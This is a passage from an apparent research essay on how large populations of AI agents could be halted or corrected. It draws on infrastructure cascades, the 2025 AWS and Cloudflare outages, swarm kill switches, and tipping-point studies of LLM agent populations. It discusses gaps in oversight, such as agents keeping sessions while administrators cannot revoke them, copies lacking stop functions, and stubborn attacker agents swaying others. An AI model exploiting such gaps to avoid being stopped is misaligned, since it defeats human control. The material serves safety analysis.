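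UCTE was investigating its own members, so its findings call for some caution. The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE (2004), refused to run a joint inquiry on the Swiss authority's terms because it would have included the companies involved. Even so, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the main inquiries, including the regulators' own, accepted the same chain of events.

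The two-way version has nevertheless become a standard example. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (Parandehgheibi and Modiano, 2013), for instance, describes a small failure that "cascaded between the two networks". The model's mathematics does not depend on the Italian case, but without that case the model loses its best-known real-world support.

### When connecting networks makes them safer

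In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) object that the model leaves out the reason for connecting a power grid to a communication network. Operators use the communication network to see overloads and to reduce supply or demand before more lines fail. A model that omits this benefit can only show the harm from connecting the two networks.

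They simulated the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines, and coupled varying shares of it to a control network. In each run they removed 5% of the nodes at random, let overloaded lines fail one after another, and checked whether the grid could still serve at least half of its demand. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, under three assumptions about how failures pass between the networks:

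- The control network never fails. More coupling made the grid more robust.
- A control node may fail when its local area loses power, with a probability equal to the share of demand cut there. More coupling still helped, though less.
- As well as losing power in this way, a control node that fails immediately takes the local generators and customers offline. More coupling made the grid more fragile.

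When the model of Buldyrev and colleagues was run on the same grid, more coupling always made the grid more vulnerable. The disagreement is therefore about whether a power station stops when it loses contact with its controller. Real stations usually keep running on local controls, as Korkali and colleagues point out, and control networks usually have batteries. Their simulations are optimistic in another way, because they assume that the control centre calculates the best possible response every minute, which the staff on duty in 2003 did not do.

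*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds, in a model, that a few connections let one network pass excess load to another, which reduces its largest cascades. With too many connections, the load it receives outweighs this benefit, and the combined system suffers larger cascades. Agents that switch to a second model company when the first goes down would shift load in the same way. If enough of them switched at once, they could overload the second company, and both companies would be down even though they share no infrastructure.

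An agent that fails closed, meaning it stops when its control connection fails, behaves like the power stations in the third simulation. This behavior is bad for reliability, but someone trying to halt the agents would want it.

### Agents and the services they share

The percentages from these models do not apply directly to AI agents. An agent cut off from the giant component can keep running, and thousands of agents may depend on one service instead of each having its own partner. The dependence also mostly runs one way, since a data centre does not need its customers' agents. It would become mutual if the provider used agents to run the data centre, and in the model of Parshani and colleagues, mutual dependence becomes dangerous when it reaches about a fifth of the supporting network. As in the models, though, an agent stops when something it needs at every step stops. Two large outages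 in late 2025 show this in practice, and also show what keeps running.

The first began in Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), the company ran several copies of an automated program that updated the address records of a database service called DynamoDB, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. One copy, running late, overwrote a new record with an old one, and another then deleted the old record as out of date. That left the database with no address, so nothing could connect to it.

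Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the failure had already spread. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes using the database. The leases had run out, and when the database returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that new leases expired before it could finish. Customers could not start new machines until engineers cleared the backlog. Clearing it created another backlog in the system that connects new machines to the network, which led automatic health checks to take working equipment out of service. The cascade spread through queues and outdated information, which the percolation model does not include.

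During the Amazon outage, users filed more than 17 million reports of problems with services from 3,500 organisations, according to Ookla figures cited in *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* (Goodin, 2025). The messaging app Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had trouble, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* Ookla's figures count complaints, so they are a better measure of how widely people noticed the outage than of how much harm it did.

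Virtual machines that were already running kept running. An agent on one of them could have kept working if its model and other services were elsewhere, while its owner lost several ways to control it. Many customers could not sign in to the management console for about an hour and a half, including some who were trying to manage machines in other regions. Customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account system there rejected legitimate users. AWS also says that a server without a lease could not process further changes to the state of its machines, such as shutdowns and reboots. It does not report any customer failing to stop a machine, but relying on a stop command that night would have been unwise.

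The second outage hit Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, on 18 November 2025. About 20% of the web relies on Cloudflare, according to Ars Technica's *Widespread Cloudflare outage blamed on mysterious traffic spike*. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) traces the fault to a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors. A change to database permissions doubled the file's size, and the software that read it crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

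Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page relied on a Cloudflare tool that checks whether visitors are human, and that tool was also down. Access, a product that companies use to control who can reach their internal applications, rejected most new logins, but the outage did not affect existing sessions. Changes to its settings failed or took effect very slowly. An agent with an open session could therefore have kept its access to a company's systems while an administrator was unable to log in to revoke it.

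The fault spread quickly because Cloudflare sends a new version of the file to its whole network every few minutes to respond to new kinds of bots. Engineers ended the outage by sending out a good version the same way. A channel that reaches a whole population within minutes can spread a fault as fast as a correction, and the same is true of an instruction file that thousands of agents fetch. A second outage, on 5 December, lasted 25 minutes, and Cloudflare (2025) attributes it to changes the company was making to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw.

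### Halting agents by cutting off a shared service

A provider could halt agents by withdrawing a service they all need, but how well this works depends on the service. Refusing requests at the model server almost immediately stops agents that have no other model. Withdrawing an identity system is slower, because agents can continue until their existing sessions or keys expire. Blocking new machines, as the AWS failure did by accident, keeps a population from growing but doesn't halt the agents already running.

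Cutting off a whole cloud region would not stop the agents best prepared for an outage. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. The outage also stopped systems only until service returned. AWS then worked through the queued tasks, and any agents waiting for those tasks would have restarted without anyone deciding that they should.

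Shutting off a service to stop agents does more harm to everyone else the larger the service is. A model company can refuse one customer's agents and keep serving the rest, and a cloud provider can suspend a single account. Turning off a whole cloud region would also stop messaging apps, online shops and other companies' systems, and the AWS reports give an idea of how many people would notice. The Italian blackout cut off electricity, an even more basic service, and trapped 30,000 people on trains, although hospitals had generators. It happened in the early hours of a Sunday and would have been worse on a weekday.

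Switching a large service back on can also take much longer than switching it off. Italy's grid collapsed within half an hour of the first fault, but the last customers waited more than 18 hours for power. Some power stations needed electricity from the grid to run their own equipment. Attempts to keep 31 large generating units running in isolation succeeded for only eight, which left fewer places to restart the grid from. AWS engineers had a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, because they had to repair some of their internal tools before continuing the recovery. Anyone planning to cut off a shared service in an emergency, or even shut down whole infrastructures, should count the hours of restoration among the drawbacks.

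The usual advice after such outages is to depend less on any one provider. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) includes a recommendation to use several vendors for internet addresses and to divide up applications so that one provider's outage does not spread. This is sensible for a hospital or a shop, but for an agent population it also removes a place from which someone could stop every agent, unless the owner adds another way to do so. Owners can avoid part of this conflict by giving the controls their own backup first. A separate login system and a separate route for stop orders would have let an administrator keep control during either outage without making the agents harder to halt.

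## Robot swarms that lose or mistrust some of their members

In the percolation models above, a failed node is removed completely. A member of a real population can also fail partially and stop doing its job while still affecting the others. Robot swarms are useful for studying this because researchers can deliberately break individual robots and time the effects on the rest.

A robot swarm is a group of robots, usually identical, that works without a leader. Each robot follows the same local rules, reacting only to what it senses nearby and to messages from its neighbours, and the group's behaviour results from these reactions. Engineers have often assumed that swarms are inherently robust because they have many interchangeable members and no central part to lose.

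### A swarm that finds a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested that assumption on ten small wheeled robots that had to travel as a group to an infrared beacon. Each robot followed three rules:

- If another robot is too close, turn away from it.
- After 2.5 seconds without having to turn away, turn towards the estimated centre of the swarm. (The robots flash infrared light so that the others can sense them.)
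- While the beacon is in view, keep slightly more distance from other robots.

The first two rules hold the group together and the third moves it. A robot can sense whether the beacon is in view but not its direction. Robots at the front see the beacon and block the view of those behind. The front robots therefore keep more distance and edge forward, the others close up behind them, and the swarm moves towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. This requires at least five robots.

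Bjerknes and Winfield then made robots fail and measured how long the swarm took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Mean time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors broken | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors broken | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs where the swarm reached the beacon |

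A robot that fails completely is only an obstacle to the others, but one whose motors fail while its electronics still work holds the swarm back, because it keeps flashing and its neighbours keep turning towards it. Healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with it. When two robots failed this way, the swarm broke down completely in four runs out of ten.

Cutting the power to a robot with broken motors would turn it into a dead one, and going by these averages, the swarm would then get away in less than half the time. So an off switch for individual robots can make a swarm more resilient as well as easier to control.

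### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

To predict how long a swarm keeps working, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard model from reliability engineering, in which a system of $N$ parts works as long as at least $k$ of them do. If robots fail independently at a rate $\lambda$, each one still works at time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the swarm works with probability

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} \left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^i \left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)^{N-i}$$

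One model of swarm reliability assumes one failure per robot every eight hours, a figure from another team's records of 13 robots. For a swarm of ten robots that needs at least five working, it predicts that reliability starts to fall quickly after about 100 minutes.

In this version, adding spare robots always helps. But the swarm must also get away from a failed robot before too many others fail, and a larger swarm takes longer to do so. Its diameter grows in proportion to the square root of $N$ and its speed falls by the same factor, so the escape time is proportional to $N$. The escape takes about $87.9N$ seconds when the failed robot has broken motors. Because two such robots in ten often stopped the swarm, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that it can cope with at most 10% of its members failing.

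With these values, reliability is about 0.9 for 20 robots, 0.5 for 40, and close to zero for 100. The tipping point is at about 35 robots, where the average share that fails during one escape reaches the 10% that the swarm can tolerate. If all failed robots were completely dead, the same calculation (387 seconds for ten robots, and a tolerance of two in ten) would put that point at about 165. If each robot failed once every 24 hours on average instead of every eight, a swarm of 70 would have a reliability of 0.9.

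The exact sizes are uncertain because the model extrapolates from ten robots and assumes every failure is of the worst kind. The direction of the effect is more convincing, at least for tasks that require robots to work together. If each robot could do the job alone, the swarm would lose little more than a failed robot's share of the work.

Bjerknes and Winfield refute the claim that swarms are robust by nature with a single counterexample. They conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system to detect faulty members and deal with them. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) later tested fixing robots before gradual faults hinder the swarm, and found that this works at least as well as reacting to faults in almost all cases.

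### Robots that send false data

A robot that moves normally but reports false readings is harder to detect than one that stands still. Engineers call such a robot Byzantine, whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) studied these robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. Their 24 robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white tiles. The right answer was 25%, but up to nine robots always reported 0%. With nine false reports, a plain average would be about 16%.

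The robots kept a shared record on a blockchain. Each robot held a copy and exchanged updates with any robot within 10 centimetres. A program stored on the blockchain applied these rules:

- Every robot can collect 20 tokens at intervals that keep doubling.
- Sending a report costs 40 tokens.
- Once the program has as many reports as there are robots, it averages them. In later rounds, it first discards any report more than 20 percentage points from the current average.
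- Robots whose reports count get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of what the rejected robots paid.

For example, if the program rejects three of 16 robots, the other 13 gain about nine tokens each. A robot whose reports keep failing runs out of tokens and must save up basic payments, which become increasingly rare, before it can send another report.

With nine of the 24 robots reporting falsely, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when none did. In simulations of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, it stayed below 3. Agreement took longer when more robots were faulty. One reason may be that the filter accepts some false reports at first. If the average starts at 16%, a report of 0% is within the allowed 20 points. The program rejects such reports only once the average rises above 20%, which presumably happens because the mix of reports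 varies from round to round.

Strobel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A cleverer robot could stay just inside the tolerance and slowly pull the average its way, although the researchers expect the honest majority to outweigh it. If more than half of the robots are faulty, nobody can trust the record. The number of robots has to be fixed and known, since otherwise one robot could pose as many. The blockchain adds at most one block every 15 seconds, which is too slow for an emergency stop.

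The token system also doesn't halt robots: one without tokens loses its influence on the shared estimate but keeps driving around. More importantly, the filter rewards agreement with the current average, whether or not that average is right. Suppose most of the robots had the wrong value and an operator gave the right one to three of them. If the two values were more than 20 points apart, the program would reject the three corrected robots and take their tokens. So a defence against a lying minority can also stop people from using a minority to correct the swarm.

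### Steering a group through a few members

In a group that follows its neighbours without filtering them, a small minority can have a lot of influence. Couzin, Krause and colleagues, in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), simulated animals that keep a minimum distance from each other and otherwise move towards their neighbours and align with them. A few informed animals also have a preferred direction $\mathbf{g}$. If $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction that an animal would take because of its neighbours, an informed one heads along

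$$\mathbf{d} + \omega\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\omega$ sets how strongly it favours its own direction. The others have no preference and cannot tell which animals are informed.

A larger group needs a smaller share of informed members to guide it with a given accuracy. In real honeybee swarms, about 5% of the bees can lead the rest to a new nest. In a simulated group of 50 with five informed members, having those five favor their preferred direction more strongly (a higher $\omega$) made the group more accurate but also more likely to split, because the informed animals pulled away from the rest.

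The group took the average of the informed animals' preferred directions when they disagreed slightly, and the direction most of them preferred when they disagreed strongly. In a group of 100, six informed animals prevailed over five, even though the other 89 had no preference and no animal knew which side was larger.

This suggests that an operator could correct a large swarm by changing a few trusted members, without the rest having to recognize them. An attacker could use the same method, and the six-against-five result means a small lead in numbers may settle the outcome. The trusted members also have to behave enough like the group for the others to keep following them. The 2025 paper *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* lists controlling leaders as one established way for people to guide swarms, along with indirect methods such as placing beacons.

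The model has two limits as a guide to control. All its uninformed animals are indifferent, but the language-model agents that a committed minority tries to sway are unlikely to be, since they usually have tasks of their own. Every simulated animal also moves at a constant speed, so the model can represent a change in the group's course but not a halt.

### A common stop receiver in every robot

People can halt or correct a whole swarm of robots through a separate channel, even if the robots coordinate with each other without a leader. Kilobots, cheap robots from Harvard, coordinate only with nearby Kilobots, but an overhead infrared controller can reprogram all of them at once in under 40 seconds, according to Popular Science's *Introducing Kilobot, a Swarm Robot Cheap Enough to Actually Swarm* (2011). In Electronic Design's *Kilobot Swarms*, one of the designers explains that switching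 a thousand robots on or off by hand would take about an hour, even at three seconds each. With the controller, one click can pause the whole swarm, put it to sleep or load a new program.

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a system the US Army Research Laboratory built to stop drones, but not to correct them. Test flights normally had one operator and one safety observer per drone, which becomes impractical as the number of drones grows. It may also be hard to see which drone is misbehaving. The ground station therefore has a switch for each of eight drones and a "kill-all" switch for when the operator cannot identify the faulty drone or several fail together.

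Each drone carries a receiver with its own radio, processor and battery, so the receiver works even if the flight controller has failed. When a stop order arrives, the receiver cuts power to the flight controller and the drone crashes, which the laboratory considers better than letting it fly away.

In a bench test, all eight receivers responded within a fraction of a second. The confirmation lights sometimes lagged because the radios could not process eight replies at once, so an operator might be briefly unsure whether every drone had stopped. In a field test, three receivers worked at up to 664 metres, though they briefly lost contact a few times until the team adjusted the antenna. When the team tested the switch on a drone sitting on the ground, its rotors kept spinning for about 2.5 seconds because the motors had a separate power supply.

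If a drone's receiver loses power or contact, the drone keeps flying. Marshall and Everson chose this so that a broken receiver would not bring down a healthy drone, but it means the system does not fail closed. The switch also cannot stop a drone that has flown out of range.

### What recent designs do when contact is lost

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts more of the control on board. Each drone has a safety monitor on separate hardware that can override the swarm software. If the drone's navigation fails, the monitor makes it land. If the drone loses contact with the rest of the swarm, the monitor sends it back to base. Each drone returns at its own altitude so that they do not collide if they all go back at once.

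How good such a monitor has to be follows from a short calculation. The flight computer is assumed to fail once in 10,000 hours, the monitor itself fails undetected once in 100 million hours, and the target is fewer than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million hours. If the monitor catches a share $C$ of the flight computer's failures, this requires

$$10^{-4}(1-C) + 10^{-8} < 10^{-7}$$

so $C$ must exceed 0.9991, and the monitor may miss at most nine failures in 10,000. This is a calculation about a proposed design that nobody has yet built or flown.

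The design fails closed when drones lose contact with one another, but not when they lose contact with people. If the ground station drops out while the drones can still reach one another, they replan and continue the mission. That makes sense for a search and rescue team that doesn't want to lose its drones behind a hill. But if someone were trying to halt the swarm, losing the ground station would leave every drone flying under the swarm's own coordination. One of the questions in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) for anyone deploying a swarm in a crisis is what it keeps doing when the link to the operator is lost.

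Giacomossi and colleagues rate unauthorized control of the swarm as catastrophic, two grades worse than losing the command link. A common stop receiver creates some of that risk, since anyone who gains control of the switch can bring down every drone. Requiring a minimum number of people to approve a stop would reduce the risk but could delay the stop.

Other recent systems combine automatic safeguards with commands from an operator. *SwarmNxt* (2026), an open platform for drone research, automatically lands any drone that leaves a safe zone or whose position estimate becomes too uncertain, and an operator can also send one command to all the drones from a dashboard. *CommandSwarm* (2026) uses a language model to turn spoken or written instructions into robot behaviour, with fixed checks on what the robots may execute. It is meant for simulations and laboratories, and the paper recommends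 adding emergency stops and operator approval before any use outside them.

A "stop" button may also fail to stop the whole swarm. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), a person steers a flock through a helper robot that the others move away from. The stop command holds the helper still, but nearby flock members may keep moving in response to the helper.

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports that messages between eight vehicles in flight took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average and never more than one second. The messages carried collision-avoidance data, but a stop order sent over the same radios would probably take about as long. Operators may take longer to adjust. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) found that when a swarm shrinks slowly, its operator's workload stays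 elevated for a while, although performance hardly suffers. Shutting down a swarm a few robots at a time might therefore relieve the operator less than expected.

### Where the comparison with software agents fails

Robots cannot copy themselves. A Kilobot takes about five minutes to build by hand, so a swarm of 1,024 takes about 85 hours, and a stopped robot stays stopped unless somebody restarts it. A software agent can start another within moments, and the new agent may lack any stop function the first one had. An operator with eight drones knows how many confirmations to wait for, but the number of software agents can change while the stop order is going out.

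The swarms in the physical experiments on faulty members were also small, with 10 and 24 robots, while Moltbook has thousands of times more agents. The threshold of about 35 robots comes from the speed and spacing of wheeled robots and has no direct equivalent in software. The effect of partial failure may apply better to software agents. An agent that can no longer use its tools but still answers messages could keep other agents waiting, whereas they might quickly replace one that had gone silent.

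For control, the largest difference between robot swarms and software agents is who can install a stop function. The Army laboratory had physical access to all of its drones and could fit each one with a receiver that ran on separate hardware. Software agents run on computers that belong to many people, and their stop function is usually software that the computer's owner can remove. Drones also run out of battery, so even one that doesn't respond to any command eventually comes down, while an agent on a server can run for as long as somebody pays for it.

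## Correcting a whole population by changing a few agents

When nobody can install a stop receiver in every agent, a supervisor can try to change a few agents and let them change the rest. The number needed depends on the goal. Steering every agent to a state chosen for it can require directly controlling most of the population. In one set of simulations, getting all the agents to adopt the same new habit took a median of about 3% of them, provided those were the agents with the most connections.

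### Steering every member separately

Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), set the stricter standard. They give each node a number, its state, which could represent how much traffic it handles or how strongly it favours an option. The states change according to

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = A\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the states, $A$ records how strongly each node acts on each other node, $\mathbf{u}$ lists the signals from an outside controller, and $B$ records which nodes receive them. A network is controllable if some choice of signals can take it from any set of states to any other in a finite time. It is structurally controllable if this works for almost all possible link strengths, so a map of who influences whom is enough to check it.

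Nodes that receive separate signals are driver nodes. To find the smallest number of them, choose as many links as possible without letting any two start at the same node or end at the same node. This set is a maximum matching. A node at the end of a chosen link can take its instructions from the node at the start of it, and every other node needs a signal of its own. With $N$ nodes and $|M|$ links in the matching, the number of drivers is

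$$N_D = \max(1,\; N - |M|)$$

The minimum of one covers networks such as a ring, where the matching reaches every node but somebody still has to supply a signal.

In a chain of five agents where each instructs the next, all four links can go into the matching, so the chain needs $5 - 4 = 1$ driver, the agent at the top. When a hub instructs $n$ leaves, every link starts at the hub, so the matching can hold only one of them, and the network needs $(n+1) - 1 = n$ drivers. A network of one supervisor and 200 sub-agents would need 200 drivers, the supervisor and all but one of the sub-agents.

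The reason is that the hub sends every leaf the same signal. If the hub's state is $x_1$ and two leaves respond with strengths $a$ and $b$, then

$$\frac{dx_2}{dt} = a x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_3}{dt} = b x_1$$

and the quantity $b x_2 - a x_3$ never changes, whatever the hub does. The hub can move both leaves but cannot choose where each one goes. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, describe the general case as a small group of superiors trying to rule a larger group of subordinates.

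A star is therefore easy to break up, since removing the hub disconnects every leaf, but in this strict sense it is about as hard to steer as a connected network can be. Albert and colleagues broke up the map of web pages by removing the best-connected 6.7%, but Liu and colleagues calculate that steering it would take separate signals to 67.7% of the pages. They also found that drivers tend to have few links. The number of drivers hardly changed when they rewired real networks at random but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, so it depends mainly on how links are distributed among the nodes.

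Networks with few links and large hubs need the most drivers. In a random network with a high mean degree $\langle k \rangle$, counting both incoming and outgoing links, the share of nodes that must be drivers is roughly $e^{-\langle k \rangle/2}$, which is under 1% at a mean degree of 10. Adding links therefore makes a population easier to steer as well as harder to break up.

### When the hub is enough

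Liu and colleagues' theory implied that about 80% of the nodes in a gene network need separate control. In *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, Müller and Schuppert (2011) objected that switching on five or fewer of a cell's roughly 30,000 genes can turn it into a different type of cell. Liu and colleagues replied that converting a cell is a smaller task than fully controlling its gene network. They wrote that in a star network, controlling the hub alone is enough if the differences between the leaves don't matter.

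Most corrections to a population of agents are of this smaller kind. For example, someone who wants every agent to stop using a faulty tool can give them all the same instruction. The linear model understates what a hub can do here. In the equations above, the hub shifts each leaf from its previous state, so leaves that started in different states stay in different states. But agents that obey a stop order all stop, regardless of what they were doing before.

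Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, criticized the calculation for assuming that a node left alone keeps its state forever. Real nodes usually drift back towards some resting level. Adding this drift gives each node a link to itself. Those self-links form a matching that covers the whole network, so the formula gives one driver for any network.

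This works in a star because leaves that forget at different rates can respond differently to one well-timed signal. If one leaf forgets within a minute and another within an hour, an old signal affects only the slower leaf. Cowan and colleagues say themselves that the conclusion is neither reasonable nor practical for real networks. They argue that engineers should ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable, meaning that control is possible on paper but hopeless in practice. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) adds that the single driver in the matching argument may have to connect to every node. (Cowan and colleagues show that a smaller set is enough if everything else is downstream of it.)

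The objection has an exception that matters for AI agents. The theory ignores exact coincidences in the strengths and rates because they almost never occur in nature, but ten thousand copies of one model running in the same software come close to such a coincidence. If they all forget at the same rate, one hub again cannot steer them separately.

The number of drivers is therefore a poor guide to how hard a population is to correct, because it depends on a modelling choice about the nodes and concerns a stronger form of control than a supervisor would normally need. Experiments in which a few agents try to change every other agent's behaviour in the same way are more informative.

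### Overturning a convention

A convention is a habit that is useful because others share it, such as using a particular name for something. A committed minority is a group that sticks to an alternative whatever the others do. If the minority is large enough, the rest of the population switches to its alternative. The share of the population at which this happens is the tipping point. Unlike the informed animals that steer a moving group, committed agents have to displace a habit the others already have.

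Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured tipping points with the naming game. When two linked agents meet, each picks one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Agents earn nothing for agreement across the whole population, but one word usually takes over.

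Calling a language model for every encounter would have cost too much. The team instead used tables from earlier work that give the probability of each choice for every possible memory. The tables came from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each model played with 11 pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short", on four networks:

- a fully connected network, where any two agents can meet
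- a power-law network with exponent 2.5, which has large hubs
- a power-law network with exponent 5, which has few of them
- a network where every agent has exactly four links

Changing only which agents could meet sometimes changed the word they settled on. With 10,000 agents, the GPT-4o population always settled on "she" over "he" when all agents could meet, but settled on "he" in 95% of runs when each agent was linked to four others. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. For three of the four models, agreement was fastest when all agents could meet and slowest with four links each, where it took up to 12 times as long.

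To find the tipping points, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents on one word and committed some of them permanently to the other. They ran each setting 200 times and looked for the smallest committed share that converted the population in at least half of the runs. The table gives the medians across all models, word pairs and directions. The share of link ends was calculated separately, using the networks' degree distributions.

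| Position of the committed agents | Large hubs: share of agents | Large hubs: share of link ends | Few hubs: share of agents | Few hubs: share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

In the network with large hubs, the hubs are more than 13 times as effective per agent as the least connected members, but the difference nearly disappears when effectiveness is measured per link. The population tips when about one in six of all agents' links lead to committed agents in the network with large hubs, and about one in eight in the network with few. Hubs seem to matter here because other agents meet them more often, so a supervisor could get the same effect by using a larger number of less connected agents.

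The simulation picks links at random, so an agent with 50 links has more than ten times as many encounters as one with four. This advantage would probably be much smaller if agents could handle only a limited number of conversations an hour.

The network with large hubs is the same kind as the earlier power-law example, which broke up only after losing 4,600 of its 10,000 members (46%), even when the most connected were removed first. Changing the convention in the network with large hubs took a median of 260 agents. A population that is hard to break up can therefore still be easy to correct.

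### How far the tipping points carry over

The share of agents needed to overturn a word varied widely between models, which the overall medians don't show. When the agents were placed at random on the network with large hubs, it took a median of 37% of the population to overturn the word that QwQ-32B populations prefer, but 14% to overturn the other word. For GPT-4o, the figures were 15% and 9%. Converting a Llama population to its preferred word usually took almost no agents, and in six word pairs between 1 and 32 agents out of 10,000 were enough with at least some placements. At the other extreme, 27 combinations of model, words, network and placement needed at least 95% of the population.

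Earlier estimates of the tipping point also vary. Passaro and colleagues cite 25% in experiments with people, 10 to 40% in theoretical models, and 2 to 67% in AI populations. A supervisor would have to measure it for the particular agents and the particular change. Corrections towards something the model already favours will probably take much less effort than corrections away from it.

The thresholds also don't establish that a population will change quickly. Each simulation could run for up to 100,000 rounds, with each agent having about two encounters per round on average. A minority that is just large enough may take far longer to change the population than an emergency allows, so meeting a time limit could require more committed agents than the table lists.

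Conventions are much simpler than goals. Apart from the model's bias, an agent in the naming game has no reason to prefer one word over another, and its only task is to match its neighbours. An agent halfway through a job for its owner has a reason to ignore neighbours who want it to do something else. The agents in the simulation are also just tables of probabilities from models released in 2024 and early 2025. They can't notice that one contact keeps repeating itself, ask it for a reason or check whom it works for. Current agents can do all of this, which could make them either harder to sway or more willing to follow a supervisor who explains the correction.

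Whether agents respond to individuals or to groups also matters. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, simulated simple rule-following agents with different starting shares of adopters of a norm. When agents met in pairs, a starting share of 5% led to 91% adoption. When they met in threes and followed the majority, a starting share of 5% led to 2% adoption, but 15% led to 97%. The threshold was about 10% for groups of three and about 15% for groups of five. In such a population, a small group of correctors could be just below the threshold and still make no visible progress.

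Lu and colleagues then tried 22 more recent language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under identical conditions, adoption of the norm ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost complete with GPT-5.4. This is a strong reason not to assume that one model's threshold applies to another.

A convention spreads when agents that adopt it go on to influence their neighbours. A halt does not spread this way, because an agent that has stopped no longer influences anyone, and the agents still running hear only from each other. To halt the population by persuasion, a supervisor would have to get the agents to agree on a time to stop and keep them all communicating until then.

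### One stubborn agent in a small group

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, ran live language models instead of tables, though in much smaller groups. Six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One, the attacker, had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The questions came from two sets of 100, one on common sense and one on choosing the right software tool for a request. The experiment used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

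The team measured how often agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the group got right when no attacker was present. This happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the centre of a star network, 33% in a fully connected group, and 24% with the attacker on a leaf of the star.

Abedini and colleagues explain the order with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group influence one another. Agent $i$ holds a belief $b_i$, which it updates each round:

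$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\Big[\alpha\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's initial belief, $\gamma$ is how firmly it holds on to that belief, $\alpha$ is how slowly it revises its current one, and $w_{ij}$ is how much attention it pays to agent $j$. The researchers fitted the equation to the beliefs that the agents reported; the agents did not calculate it themselves. Although it is linear, the equation explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in those beliefs, depending on the model and the questions.

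When the discussion settles, each ordinary agent's belief is a mix of its initial belief and its neighbours' beliefs. The neighbours' share of the mix is

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

In a group of $N$, an attacker at the hub who never changes its mind determines a share $\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\psi$ of the average final belief. The formulas for the other positions also depend on how much attention the attacker gets. If $\psi$ is 0.5 and agents pay equal attention to all their contacts, the shares are:

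| Attacker's position | 6 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58.3% | 50.5% |
| Any position in a fully connected group | 30.6% | 2.0% |
| Leaf of a star | 22.9% | 1.3% |

The figures for six agents are close to the measured success rates, although they represent a different quantity and the value of $\psi$ is only an example. Adding agents weakens the influence of one attacker among many equals but barely affects one at the hub, because each leaf listens only to the hub, however many leaves there are. Nobody has tested the prediction for 100 agents, but in experiments with groups of four to eight, adding agents generally reduced the attacker's success, though the reduction was smallest when the attacker was at the hub.

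If $\gamma$ is zero, ordinary agents have no lasting attachment to their initial beliefs, and $\psi$ equals 1. A single agent that never changes its belief eventually converts every agent connected to it, directly or indirectly, even if it has only one neighbor. This would make the population very easy to correct, but the correction would last only until another stubborn agent arrived.

### The same positions serve supervisors and attackers

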